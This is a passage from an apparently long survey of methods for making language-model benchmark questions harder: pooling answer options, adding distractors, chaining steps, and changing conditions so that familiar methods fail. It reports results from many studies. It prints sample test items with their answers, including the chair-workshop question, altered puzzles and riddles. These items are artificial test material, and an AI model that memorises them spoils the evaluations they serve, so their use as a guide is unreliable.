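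Pooling the options from five four-option questions produces a list of 20. The chance of guessing all five answers falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,860,480 (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16). The researchers tested 18 models in September 2026, with reasoning switched off where possible, and every model scored lower on every test when the options were pooled. The table gives accuracy per question, first with separate options and then with pooled ones. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

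| Model | QuALITY | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% → 92.3% | 89.8% → 88.6% | 88.7% → 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% → 87.3% | 77.6% → 72.2% | 64.8% → 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% → 69.0% | 56.1% → 44.2% | 42.4% → 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% → 56.2% | 76.5% → 68.7% | 65.5% → 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% → 46.7% | 42.6% → 25.0% | 31.6% → 23.4% |

On QuALITY, pooling widened the gap between the best and worst models from 25 points to 46. Among the top models, the gap between the two Gemini models grew only from 3.9 points to 5.0.

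The longer list doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers kept 20 options but replaced the wrong ones with correct answers to questions about other passages, every model did at least as well on QuALITY as it had with separate options, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 98.5%. This is strong evidence that only tempting options make a question harder.

Pooling can create false difficulty if an option written for one question also answers another. When three models screened the QuALITY lists, at least two flagged a second acceptable answer for 7.5% of questions. Ambiguity could therefore account for all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 3.2-point drop on that test, but not all of Qwen2.5-7B's 24-point drop.

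Larger groups of questions make a perfect score less likely, mostly because a model has more chances to make a mistake. As groups grew from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B answered entirely correctly fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%.

In another version, the researchers deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions in each group and allowed the model to answer "none". This rewrite changes the correct answer to those two questions, but the new answer is obviously "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of the remaining answers for 17% of the questions whose correct answer had been deleted, and it wrongly chose "none" for 20% of the others. Seven of the eight open-weight text models made the first mistake on at least 87% of the questions with deleted answers. When "none of these" was printed as an option in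 ordinary multiple choice, the rate of that mistake fell to between 10% and 56% across all eleven text models. The models may therefore fail partly because the grouped format makes it less clear that they can answer "none".

### Is ignoring irrelevant text part of the ability?

Al Nazi and colleagues argue that real mathematical problems often come with plausible but useless facts, and Lee and colleagues argue the same about the search results and old conversations that assistants read. On this view, a test with no irrelevant information overstates what a model can do. Qu and Gomes's results give this view some support, because a solver can hardly choose the right calculations without deciding which facts matter.

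But school problems normally include only what the solver needs, so trying to use every number is a sensible habit. A model that subtracts the cost of the wood may have wrongly assumed that every number was relevant, which is a different fault from being bad at arithmetic. People are distractible too. Yang and colleagues cite the flanker task, a psychology experiment in which people respond more slowly and less accurately as distractors increase.

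One way to separate the two explanations is to tell the model that some of the text may be irrelevant. Lam and colleagues told models to ignore comments in the code. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 scored 92.1% without misleading comments, 70.2% with them, and 82.1% with both the comments and the instruction. The instruction recovered about half of DeepSeek-V3's loss, but only about a quarter of GPT-4o's. The remaining loss seems to come from models failing to ignore the comments even when told to.

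Whether that failure should count depends on what the test is for. In a mathematics benchmark, distractors also test reading and judgement, so the evaluator should report the score with distractors separately from the main score. For an assistant that has to work from long documents, the score with distractors is probably more useful.

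## Adding steps and joining questions together

Even a solver who reads carefully has to work through an extra step, whereas they can ignore a distractor once they recognise it. A mistake in the extra step usually makes the final answer wrong.

### Four ways to add steps

| Operation | Applied to the chair question | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Append a calculation | "It pays 10% of its takings in tax, and its four owners share the rest equally. How much does each owner get?" | $1,620 |
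| Hide a value behind a sub-question | "Each of its 3 carpenters finishes a chair every 2 hours of an 8-hour day" replaces "makes 12 chairs a day" | $7,200, as before |
| Feed the answer into another question | "Let X be the workshop's takings. A van costs X dollars new and loses 10% of its value each year. What is it worth after 2 years?" | $5,832 |
| Combine two skills | "Each chair has a 1 in 20 chance of failing inspection, and the workshop sells only those that pass. What are its expected takings?" | $6,840 |

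In the first row, $720 of the $7,200 goes to tax, and the owners split the remaining $6,480. Only the question in the second row has the same answer as before. For the others, the evaluator can start from the old answer and do the added step, which is much easier than solving a new question from scratch.

Each added step has to affect the final answer. If the question ended "Does each owner get more than $1,000?", a solver who forgot the tax would get $1,800 instead of $1,620 and still correctly answer yes. The result of each step also has to be a valid input for the next. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) joins a programming task that adds two integers to one that multiplies the odd digits of a positive integer. But the sum can be negative, and the joined task gives no rule for that case.

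One way to join two questions is to use the answer to the first as a number in the second. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) replaced a number in one GSM8K question with X, the answer to another. In one pair, X is the number of female unicorns in Scotland (6). The second question gives the size of Peter's locker as X cubic inches and asks for the size of Timothy's, which is eight times as big (48). A program recomputed the second answer with the new number. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each changed question, and the researchers removed questions where fewer than four solutions agreed with the program. They also edited about a quarter of the questions by hand so they made sense.

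*R-Horizon* (2025) chains questions without changing their answers, so they don't need to be recomputed. If the first answer is 809 and the second question uses the number 4, the solver must subtract 805 from the first answer to get that 4. A program can therefore chain almost any questions with whole-number answers.

The drawback is that a solver may be able to answer a later question without the earlier answer. In one example, the question specifies a 13th root of unity that isn't equal to a number calculated from the previous answer, and anyone who knows the topic will guess that the number is 1. Chaining also leaves the original answers unchanged, so a model can reuse any it has memorised. Models often got the last question right after getting an earlier one wrong, and the researchers suspect contamination. *R-Horizon* reduces this problem by counting a chain as solved only if every answer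 in it is right. An evaluator who wants to mark only the last answer should change the numbers in the questions, as Hosseini and colleagues did.

### The simple prediction

Suppose a question needs *k* steps and a solver gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is *p*ᵏ.

| Reliability of each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
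|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Over ten steps, the 4-point gap between the first two solvers grows to 30 points, but the last two are still less than a point apart. Adding a few steps therefore can't separate models that get nearly every step right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a solver's chance of success falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. The chance falls to 50% after about 14 steps for a solver with 95% reliability per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

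Real solvers don't behave quite like this. A solver that catches and fixes half of its mistakes raises its accuracy per step from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of completing ten steps from 60% to 78%. Uneven ability across questions also raises the completion rate. If a model gets every step right on half the questions and 90% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but it completes ten steps 67% of the time.

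Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Among models answering without reasoning first, the best, Qwen3-32B, almost always got the first turn right but had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more they added, the less accurate models became at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. The wrong totals did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on.

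This effect matters less than it may seem if every step has to be right, because the chain has already failed at the first mistake. Success falls below *p*ᵏ only when accuracy drops while all the earlier steps are still correct. That happened too, but mostly in smaller models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors.

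### Early tests of the prediction

*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) introduced MATH², a set of 210 questions that each combine two skills from the MATH test. The researchers had a model list the skills that MATH requires, and after grouping there were 114. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models then wrote questions for random pairs of skills, such as calculating areas and working with prime numbers, and graduate students checked and revised the questions.

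If a model's MATH score is its average success rate across skills, its success rate on random pairs should be close to the square of that score. It usually was:

| Model | MATH | MATH score squared | MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% | 67.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |
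| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.1% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8% | 21.0% | 19.1% |

The close match may be partly luck. The students often picked questions that models had got wrong, edited 62% of those they kept, and looked for small changes that would make them harder, so a different team could have produced an easier or harder set from the same pairs of skills. For the stronger chat models, adding about 0.85 to every question's difficulty on the item response scale fits almost as well as squaring, though squaring fits the weak models better. Three of the five reasoning models clearly beat the prediction, perhaps because they correct some of their own mistakes.

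Hosseini and colleagues found that most models scored lower on pairs of chained questions than the product of their scores on the separate questions. In each of four model families, this shortfall was 2 to 12 times larger for the cheaper model than for the more expensive one, even when the two had similar GSM8K scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the much harder MATH questions but under 60% of the chained grade-school questions.

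Some models missed details in the first question, such as "each" or "per month", because a second question followed it. Others solved the first question but got the second wrong. Putting an unrelated question before the second one did little harm, so the difficulty came mainly from having to use the earlier answer.

Programming showed a larger shortfall. In EvoEval, Xia and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval problems, then checked every problem and solution by hand. In one set, the rewrites added constraints or reasoning steps, and in another they merged two problems into one. Across 51 models, average scores fell by 58.7% of their original value on the first set and 78.1% on the second. GPT-4's score fell from 82.3% on HumanEval to 52% on the first set and 53% on the second.

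Of the 100 merged problems, 93 combined two problems that GPT-4 had solved separately, but it solved only 50 of those 93. Merging can add new logic, so the researchers also built chains in which the second function simply takes the first one's output. GPT-4 solved 75% of the chains whose two parts it had solved separately. GPT-4-Turbo solved 47%, less than the 62% for a DeepSeek coding model that had done worse on HumanEval. This suggests part of the shortfall came from how models interpreted the joined instructions.

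### Reasoning models and longer chains

The later studies are more relevant to current models, and their results depend heavily on the task. *R-Horizon* tested 25 reasoning models on chains of up to five questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The prediction in this table is the single-question score raised to the fifth power.

| Model and test | One question | Five, predicted | Five, observed |
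|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |

The simple prediction is nearly right in the first row and far too high in the other two. Models may have seen more of the 2024 questions, and chaining does not change the answers to those questions. Each set has only 28 usable seeds, so a few awkward questions could have a large effect.

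Much of the shortfall seems to occur because models manage long responses poorly. They spent more of their reasoning on the early questions and often stopped before answering all the questions. Mistakes in calculating the links were fairly rare, but a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still did worse on linked MATH-500 questions than on the same number of unlinked ones in a single prompt.

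Training can remove a large part of this difficulty. The same small model scored 93.6% on single MATH-500 questions but only 11.8% on chains of eight, compared with the simple prediction of 59%. After training on chains of four, it scored 50.6% on chains of eight, though its score on single questions rose by just one point. After training on single questions instead, it scored 8.4% on chains of eight. A test built from chains could therefore become much easier once developers train on similar chains.

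Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model without long reasoning. One of their chains has three links:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which brings in $10.
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, and her relatives give her $45, so she needs another $5.
3. James writes a letter with that many pages to two friends twice a week, or 1,040 pages a year.

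The model solved 82.8% of single questions. If errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of two-link chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by multiplying the single-question success rate, *p*, by a second factor at each link. This factor represents the skill of keeping track of earlier results, and they suggest it may shrink as chains grow. The published scores imply values of 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth links, so chaining clearly adds difficulty, but the factor does not decline steadily.

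Frontier models did much better when the steps were simple and the order was given. Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up a long list of word values in a single response, and found the longest list each could total correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,800 steps, Claude one in 1,900 and Gemini one in 540. At those rates, all three would score above 98% on a ten-step question, so only a very long task would separate them.

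These are 2025 models, and the lists would probably have to be even longer to be hard for the leading models of December 2026. An evaluator who used such lists would also have to forbid code, since a short program can add thousands of numbers without a mistake. Adding two or three steps to a school problem is unlikely to make it hard for a current frontier model, because two extra clauses already made little difference to o1-preview in GSM-Symbolic.

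### Longer versus conceptually harder

In the running-total task, the next step is always clear, but most hard problems also require the solver to find the steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, measured how much finding the steps adds to difficulty. They had GPT-5.4 break each mathematics problem into intermediate goals, then tested models with no help, with the list of goals, and with the list plus the answer to each goal.

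With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 35 MATH-500 problems it had failed in an earlier screening rose from 10.0% to 37.9% when it was given the list alone. With a list from a different problem, accuracy was 7.9%, so the improvement came from the content of the list. In a trial with only ten programming problems, the share of successful attempts rose from 6.5% to 41.2% with the list, and to 88.8% when the model also received working code for the parts.

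A rewrite that spells out its steps tells the solver which intermediate results to calculate. To make a question harder, the generator should usually state the facts and leave the solver to work out those steps. *LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark of 2,500 expert-designed problems, is built this way. Frontier models can handle each step on its own, but they have to find their way through a network of connected steps. When the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Newer models may well do much better.

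Wang and colleagues also report a "composition gap". Six models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, could solve every intermediate goal separately, yet failed 33% to 48% of 354 problems even when given all the intermediate answers. Removing apparent marking errors lowered the failure rates to between 24% and 37%.

This is weaker evidence about joining steps than it first appears. The researchers chose problems on which a small Qwen model showed a similar pattern, and they counted a goal as solved if a model got it right at least once in eight attempts. A model that solves a goal only 30% of the time would pass that test 94% of the time. They also never tested the final step on its own, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. That step may be the hardest one, even for a model that has all the intermediate answers.

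Without guidance, language models tend to make solutions longer. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* warns that models often confuse difficulty with tedious calculation. One generated question asked for the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a solver can find by brute force. The human editor asked instead for the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number is far too large to work out comfortably by hand, but because 17 is odd, it is divisible by 23 + 17 = 40, and so by 2 and 5. A quick check rules out 3, so the answer is 7. The next section covers edits like this, which require a new method.

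Generators also lengthen questions by bundling, which means asking for several unrelated results at once. This can leave part of a question without a clear answer. In *AgenticMath* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote a training problem about workers loading 6,000 cubic blocks into a truck, which asked how long the job takes and how large the base of the truck must be. The job takes 6 hours, but the size of the base depends on how the blocks are stacked. It must be 24,000 square units if they lie in one layer and 12,000 if they lie in two. The model that reviewed the problem gave it 4 out of 5 on every criterion, and its only suggested change was clearer wording.

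The system's main rewriting prompt is meant to prevent this. Its instructions for adding steps require "a single, cohesive mathematical problem" in which each hidden step supplies the input to the next, and the problem must have one definite answer. A single answer is easier to mark automatically and needs no rule for partial credit.

Bundling also lowers scores without making any part harder, because each extra part is another chance to make a mistake, just like each extra question in a pooled group. Marking the parts separately would give the evaluator more information from the same responses. The chair question with tax and four owners avoids this problem because the solver needs the takings to find the tax, and the amount left after tax to find each owner's share.

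## Changing the conditions so that the old method fails

Changing a condition in a question can make the solver's usual method give a wrong answer, so the solver has to notice the change and find another approach. This differs from adding a step, which creates more work but leaves the rest of the method intact.

### When a condition defeats the method

Some new conditions only add work. If the workshop closes on the second Monday, it makes chairs on 14 days instead of 15 and takes in $6,720. The solver has to count the days again, but multiplying days, chairs and price still works. It stops working if demand is limited:

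> A workshop starts with no stock. It makes 12 chairs a day, works 5 days a week and sells each chair for $40. Customers want 50 chairs in the first week, 65 in the second and 75 in the third. At the end of each week the workshop can store up to 5 unsold chairs, and it scraps the rest. How much money does it take in over 3 weeks?

| Week | Chairs available | Demand | Sold | Stored | Scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
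| 1 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The workshop sells 175 chairs and takes in $7,000. Direct multiplication still gives $7,200. Comparing total demand with total output also gives $7,200, because customers want 190 chairs and the workshop makes only 180. A solver who forgets about storage gets $6,800.

To write a rewrite like this, the evaluator or the generator would:

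1. Find an assumption that the seed's method depends on. Here it is that the workshop sells every chair.
2. Add a condition that makes the assumption false, and choose numbers for which it matters. If customers wanted 70 chairs every week, the workshop would still sell all 180, and the new condition would be only a distractor.
3. Solve the new question in another way, such as the week-by-week table.
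4. Check that the old method, and any obvious patch to it, gives a different answer.

New conditions also tend to leave gaps in the question. If the same demand came in the order 75, 50, 65, the workshop would turn away 15 customers in the first week, and the answer would depend on whether they waited or went elsewhere, which the question leaves open. The workshop would take in $7,200 if they waited and $7,000 if they went elsewhere. This doesn't matter in the order above, because the only shortage comes in the last week.

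A single condition can also make a fast algorithm fail, as the third table did in the seating problem. In tests by Sayeedi and colleagues, models scored 24.6 points lower on the NP-complete seeds than on their counterparts in P.

### Small edits to competition mathematics

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest experiment on making the old method fail. It contains two rewrites of each of 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH. One rewrite can still be solved by the original method and usually has new numbers. The other changes the problem so that this method no longer works, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial, removing a symmetry, or making a number too large for trial and error. Both rewrites had to stay close to the original text and have an answer different from the original's.

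Twelve PhD students wrote the rewrites, and a second person checked each answer. The researchers then reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. The results therefore show what careful human edits can do, and a language model without human help may well do worse.

| Model | Original | Method kept | Method broken | Drop, original to broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 |
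| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | 31.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 22.6 |
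| NuminaMath-7B | 43.7% | 40.1% | 17.2% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9% | 41.9% | 26.5% | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 37.3% | 33.3% | 13.6% | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 26.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 36.6% | 36.2% | 14.7% | 21.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 15.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 11.8 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 15.4 |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 12.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 5.4 |

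The paper's abstract gives drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Those figures compare the two kinds of rewrite with each other, not with the original problems.

Rewrites that kept the original method lowered most models' accuracy only slightly. The exception is MetaMath-13B, whose accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's training set but rose slightly on problems from the test set. It appears to have memorised the training problems.

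Changing the conditions so that the old method failed lowered every model's score, including the strongest. The three reasoning models (o1-mini, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) lost fewer points than GPT-4o, but o1-mini's errors rose from 16 to 60. On the item response scale, difficulty rose by about 1.5 for o1-mini, 1.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 1.1 for GPT-4o, so reasoning gave no added protection by that measure. By contrast, the new numbers and extra clauses in GSM-Symbolic barely affected the best models of the same period.

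### How often models used the old method

The rewrites that broke the method also needed harder mathematics, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model was following the old method. Huang and colleagues therefore inspected 20 errors on these rewrites, all from problems where the model had solved the original or the version that kept the method. They estimated that the old method or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The sample is small. If it was 20 errors per model, the 95% interval for o1-mini runs from about 22% to 61%.

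In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the rewrite, the three give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit between the other two, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It answered correctly in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

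Models rarely repeat the old answer like this. Such repeats made up 14% to 16% of the errors for o1-mini and the two Gemini 2.0 models, and under 10% for every other model. Applying the old method to the new conditions usually produces a new wrong answer, so an evaluator who only looks for the seed's answer will miss most cases of this mistake.

The researchers also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking them each rewritten problem. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 58.4% to 83.2% on problems where the original method still worked, but only from 38.7% to 49.5% on problems where it didn't. On the latter, o1-mini's accuracy stayed at 78.5% because it gained 24 correct answers and lost 24. Huang and colleagues conclude that the original solution can mislead a model as well as help it, though some of those 48 results would have changed on a second attempt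 even without the original solution.

Models were not allowed to run code in this experiment, because a brute-force search solves many of the problems. For the round-table problem, a short program can list all 720 ways to pick three people in order and count the 20 that qualify. Much of the added difficulty would presumably disappear for a model that can use tools.

There is less evidence about newer models on mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) reports that GPT-5 fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on rewritten AIME 2024 problems and stayed at 100% on rewrites of an easier competition, AMC 2023. The AIME drop is only two problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. *RIDE* also used several kinds of rewrite, so its scores don't isolate the effect of making the old method fail.

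### Changing the solution before the question

Programming offers better evidence on the models of 2026, because a program can compute the new answers. A generator normally writes the new question first and then tries to solve it. If the question is ambiguous, the generator may solve it under its own interpretation without detecting the ambiguity.

*BenchEvolver*, published in June 2026, reverses the order:

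1. The generator receives the seed's reference solution and changes it into a program that needs a substantially different algorithm. It also explains why the old program would fail.
2. It runs the new program to get the correct outputs for some example inputs.
3. It writes a problem statement to match the program, then a set of hidden tests ranging from small inputs to very large ones.
4. The system checks that the statement, program and tests agree, with a three-way comparison that a later section describes.
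5. A solver panel attempts the problem, four times per model. The system keeps the problem only if it is sufficiently harder than the seed.
6. An accepted problem becomes the starting point for the next round. The generator also sees a record of what has worked, what has failed and why.

For the chair question, the generator would replace the single multiplication with a loop that tracks stock week by week, run it to get $7,000, and then describe each rule in the loop in words. Because the answer comes from running the program, it is correct for that program. The remaining risk is that the written statement doesn't match the program, for instance because it leaves out what happens to customers who can't get a chair. The prompt for writing statements guards against one common mismatch by requiring the generator to state the program's tie-breaking rule when several answers could be equally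 good.

In one of the paper's examples, changing a single operation makes the old method fail. The seed question gives a list of numbers and asks how many other lists have the same differences between neighbours, with each entry inside given limits. Every such list is the original with one constant added to each entry, so the solver finds the range of constants that each limit allows and takes the overlap. The rewrite replaces subtraction with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. The allowed values no longer form a range. For example, *x* XOR 2 lies between 1 and 4 when *x* is 0, 1, 3 or 6. The solver therefore can't find the answer by overlapping ranges and has to work through the binary digits.

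A method can also fail when the problem gets larger. Another seed requires finding the largest value that appears exactly once in a list, which takes a single count. The rewrite requires finding that value for up to 500,000 different stretches of the list, and counting again for each one would take far too long.

The researchers tested the order of steps by running the system on 65 LiveCodeBench problems, with GPT-5.4-mini as the generator, and then removing one part at a time. The middle columns show the share of seeds that produced at least one accepted rewrite.

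| Version | Easy seeds | Medium seeds | Hard seeds | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 54.5% | 47.8% | 30.0% | 79.3% |
| Solution first, no record of past attempts | 59.1% | 65.2% | 45.0% | 86.2% |
| Solution first, full system | 77.3% | 69.6% | 60.0% | 97.7% |

Overall, the full system succeeded with 45 of the 65 seeds and the statement-first version with 29. That difference is too large to be chance, but the figures for each level are rough because each level had only 20 to 23 seeds. The advantage also depends on the record of past attempts. Without it, the solution-first version succeeded with 37 seeds.

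The validity figures are less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 judged validity, and only for problems that had already passed the system's own checks. The 97.7% figure is for the best of the four generators tested; with Gemini 3 Flash, 89.9% of accepted problems were valid. Since each seed could produce at most three accepted rewrites, the 79.3% figure is based on fewer than 90 problems and could be off by several percentage points.

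### How the rewritten problems affected frontier models

The researchers then rewrote problems that the solver panel had found easy and tested eight models. For LiveCodeBench's hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the rewrites, and the panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. These 43 seeds produced 55 rewrites. The last column gives scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus, the 91-problem benchmark the researchers built from the results.

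| Model | Hard seeds | Rewrites | Accuracy drop | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | 34.8 | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% | 39.7 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% | 45.1 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 50.5% | 37.3 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | 60.5 | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.0% | 43.2% | 38.8 | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.7% | 21.7% | 58.0 | 29.6% |
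| Qwen-3.7-Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | 15.8 | 47.5% |

The average fell from 87.0% to 45.7%. On a separate set of 35 rewritten medium problems, it fell from 96.5% to 69.6%. These are among the largest drops that any kind of rewrite has caused in frontier models of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 43% of its attempts at problems it had written, which shows that a model that starts from the solution can write problems it can't reliably solve.

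The selection trap can't explain all of this, because the smallest drop (Qwen's) and the largest (DeepSeek's) both belong to models outside the panel. But the panel may have affected the ranking. Qwen ranked last on the seeds, which the researchers chose because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve them, and second on the rewrites, which the system kept because those two models struggled with them. Every request also had a ten-minute limit, so some failures may be answers that came too late.

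LiveCodeBench-Plus contains 64 of the rewrites and 27 difficult original problems. Its spread of scores is partly a result of selection, since the researchers dropped every problem that the eight models together solved more than 75% or less than 5% of the time. The rewrites of hard problems are better evidence that rewriting restores a test's ability to tell models apart, because the eight models were 23 points apart on the seeds and 41 points apart on the rewrites. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any of these and would presumably score higher.

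Six competitive programming experts also rated the rewrites harder than the seeds, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, average difficulty rose from 1.83 to 3.21, and clarity rose from 4.45 to 4.83. In 95.6% of the groups they reviewed, at least one rewrite needed a type of algorithm that its seed didn't. The experts didn't solve the problems under test conditions, but their judgments are still good evidence that the method had changed and that confusing wording didn't cause the drop.

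Training on such problems seems to remove only some of the difficulty. After the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on its own rewrites, its accuracy on the 35 medium rewrites (made by a different generator) rose from 30.5% to 38.2%. Training on the seeds alone raised it to 33.7%.

### When the change makes a famous puzzle easy

Changing a condition can also remove the difficulty. If the seed question is a famous puzzle, models may still give the puzzle's usual answer, even when a child could solve the changed version.

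Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles in this way. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. A proof shows that they can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. o1 answered this version correctly, but only after working through the reasoning in the original proof.

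To test whether the famous wording was the cause, the researchers replaced the chameleons in 64 of the easy versions with football fans who switch clubs when they meet.

| Model | Famous puzzle (97) | Easy version (97) | Easy version (64) | Easy version, new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
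| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models tested on the smaller set did better in the new setting, so the familiar text caused some of the failures. It doesn't seem to have caused all of them. o3 still failed a fifth of the supposedly obvious questions there, either because it recognised the puzzle anyway or because some of the questions were unclear.

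The problem persisted into 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

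Models appear to fail the altered riddles because they remember the originals. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. A model that could recite a riddle was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version. The models ran without extended reasoning, which may exaggerate the problem. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over both kinds of question, so it must have solved at least about 82% of the altered ones.

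More reasoning does not always help. In the classic puzzle about breeding rabbits, the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a version in which the starting pair is "permanently infertile." A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. The reasoning model gave the Fibonacci answer, because its reasoning dismissed the literal meaning as too trivial to be intended and treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile.

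*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar error with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and offers the contestant a chance to switch to the other closed one. Switching is right in the classic version, but several models still recommended it when the problem was changed so that staying was right.

### Hard or merely misleading?

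The altered puzzles have a low pass rate, so they are hard by the definition used for solver panels. But they require less reasoning than their seeds, and most people can answer them. Models fail them because they have memorized the seed puzzles. Adding such questions to a mathematics test would lower scores without testing harder mathematics, and could rank a model that has memorized many puzzles below one that has memorized few.

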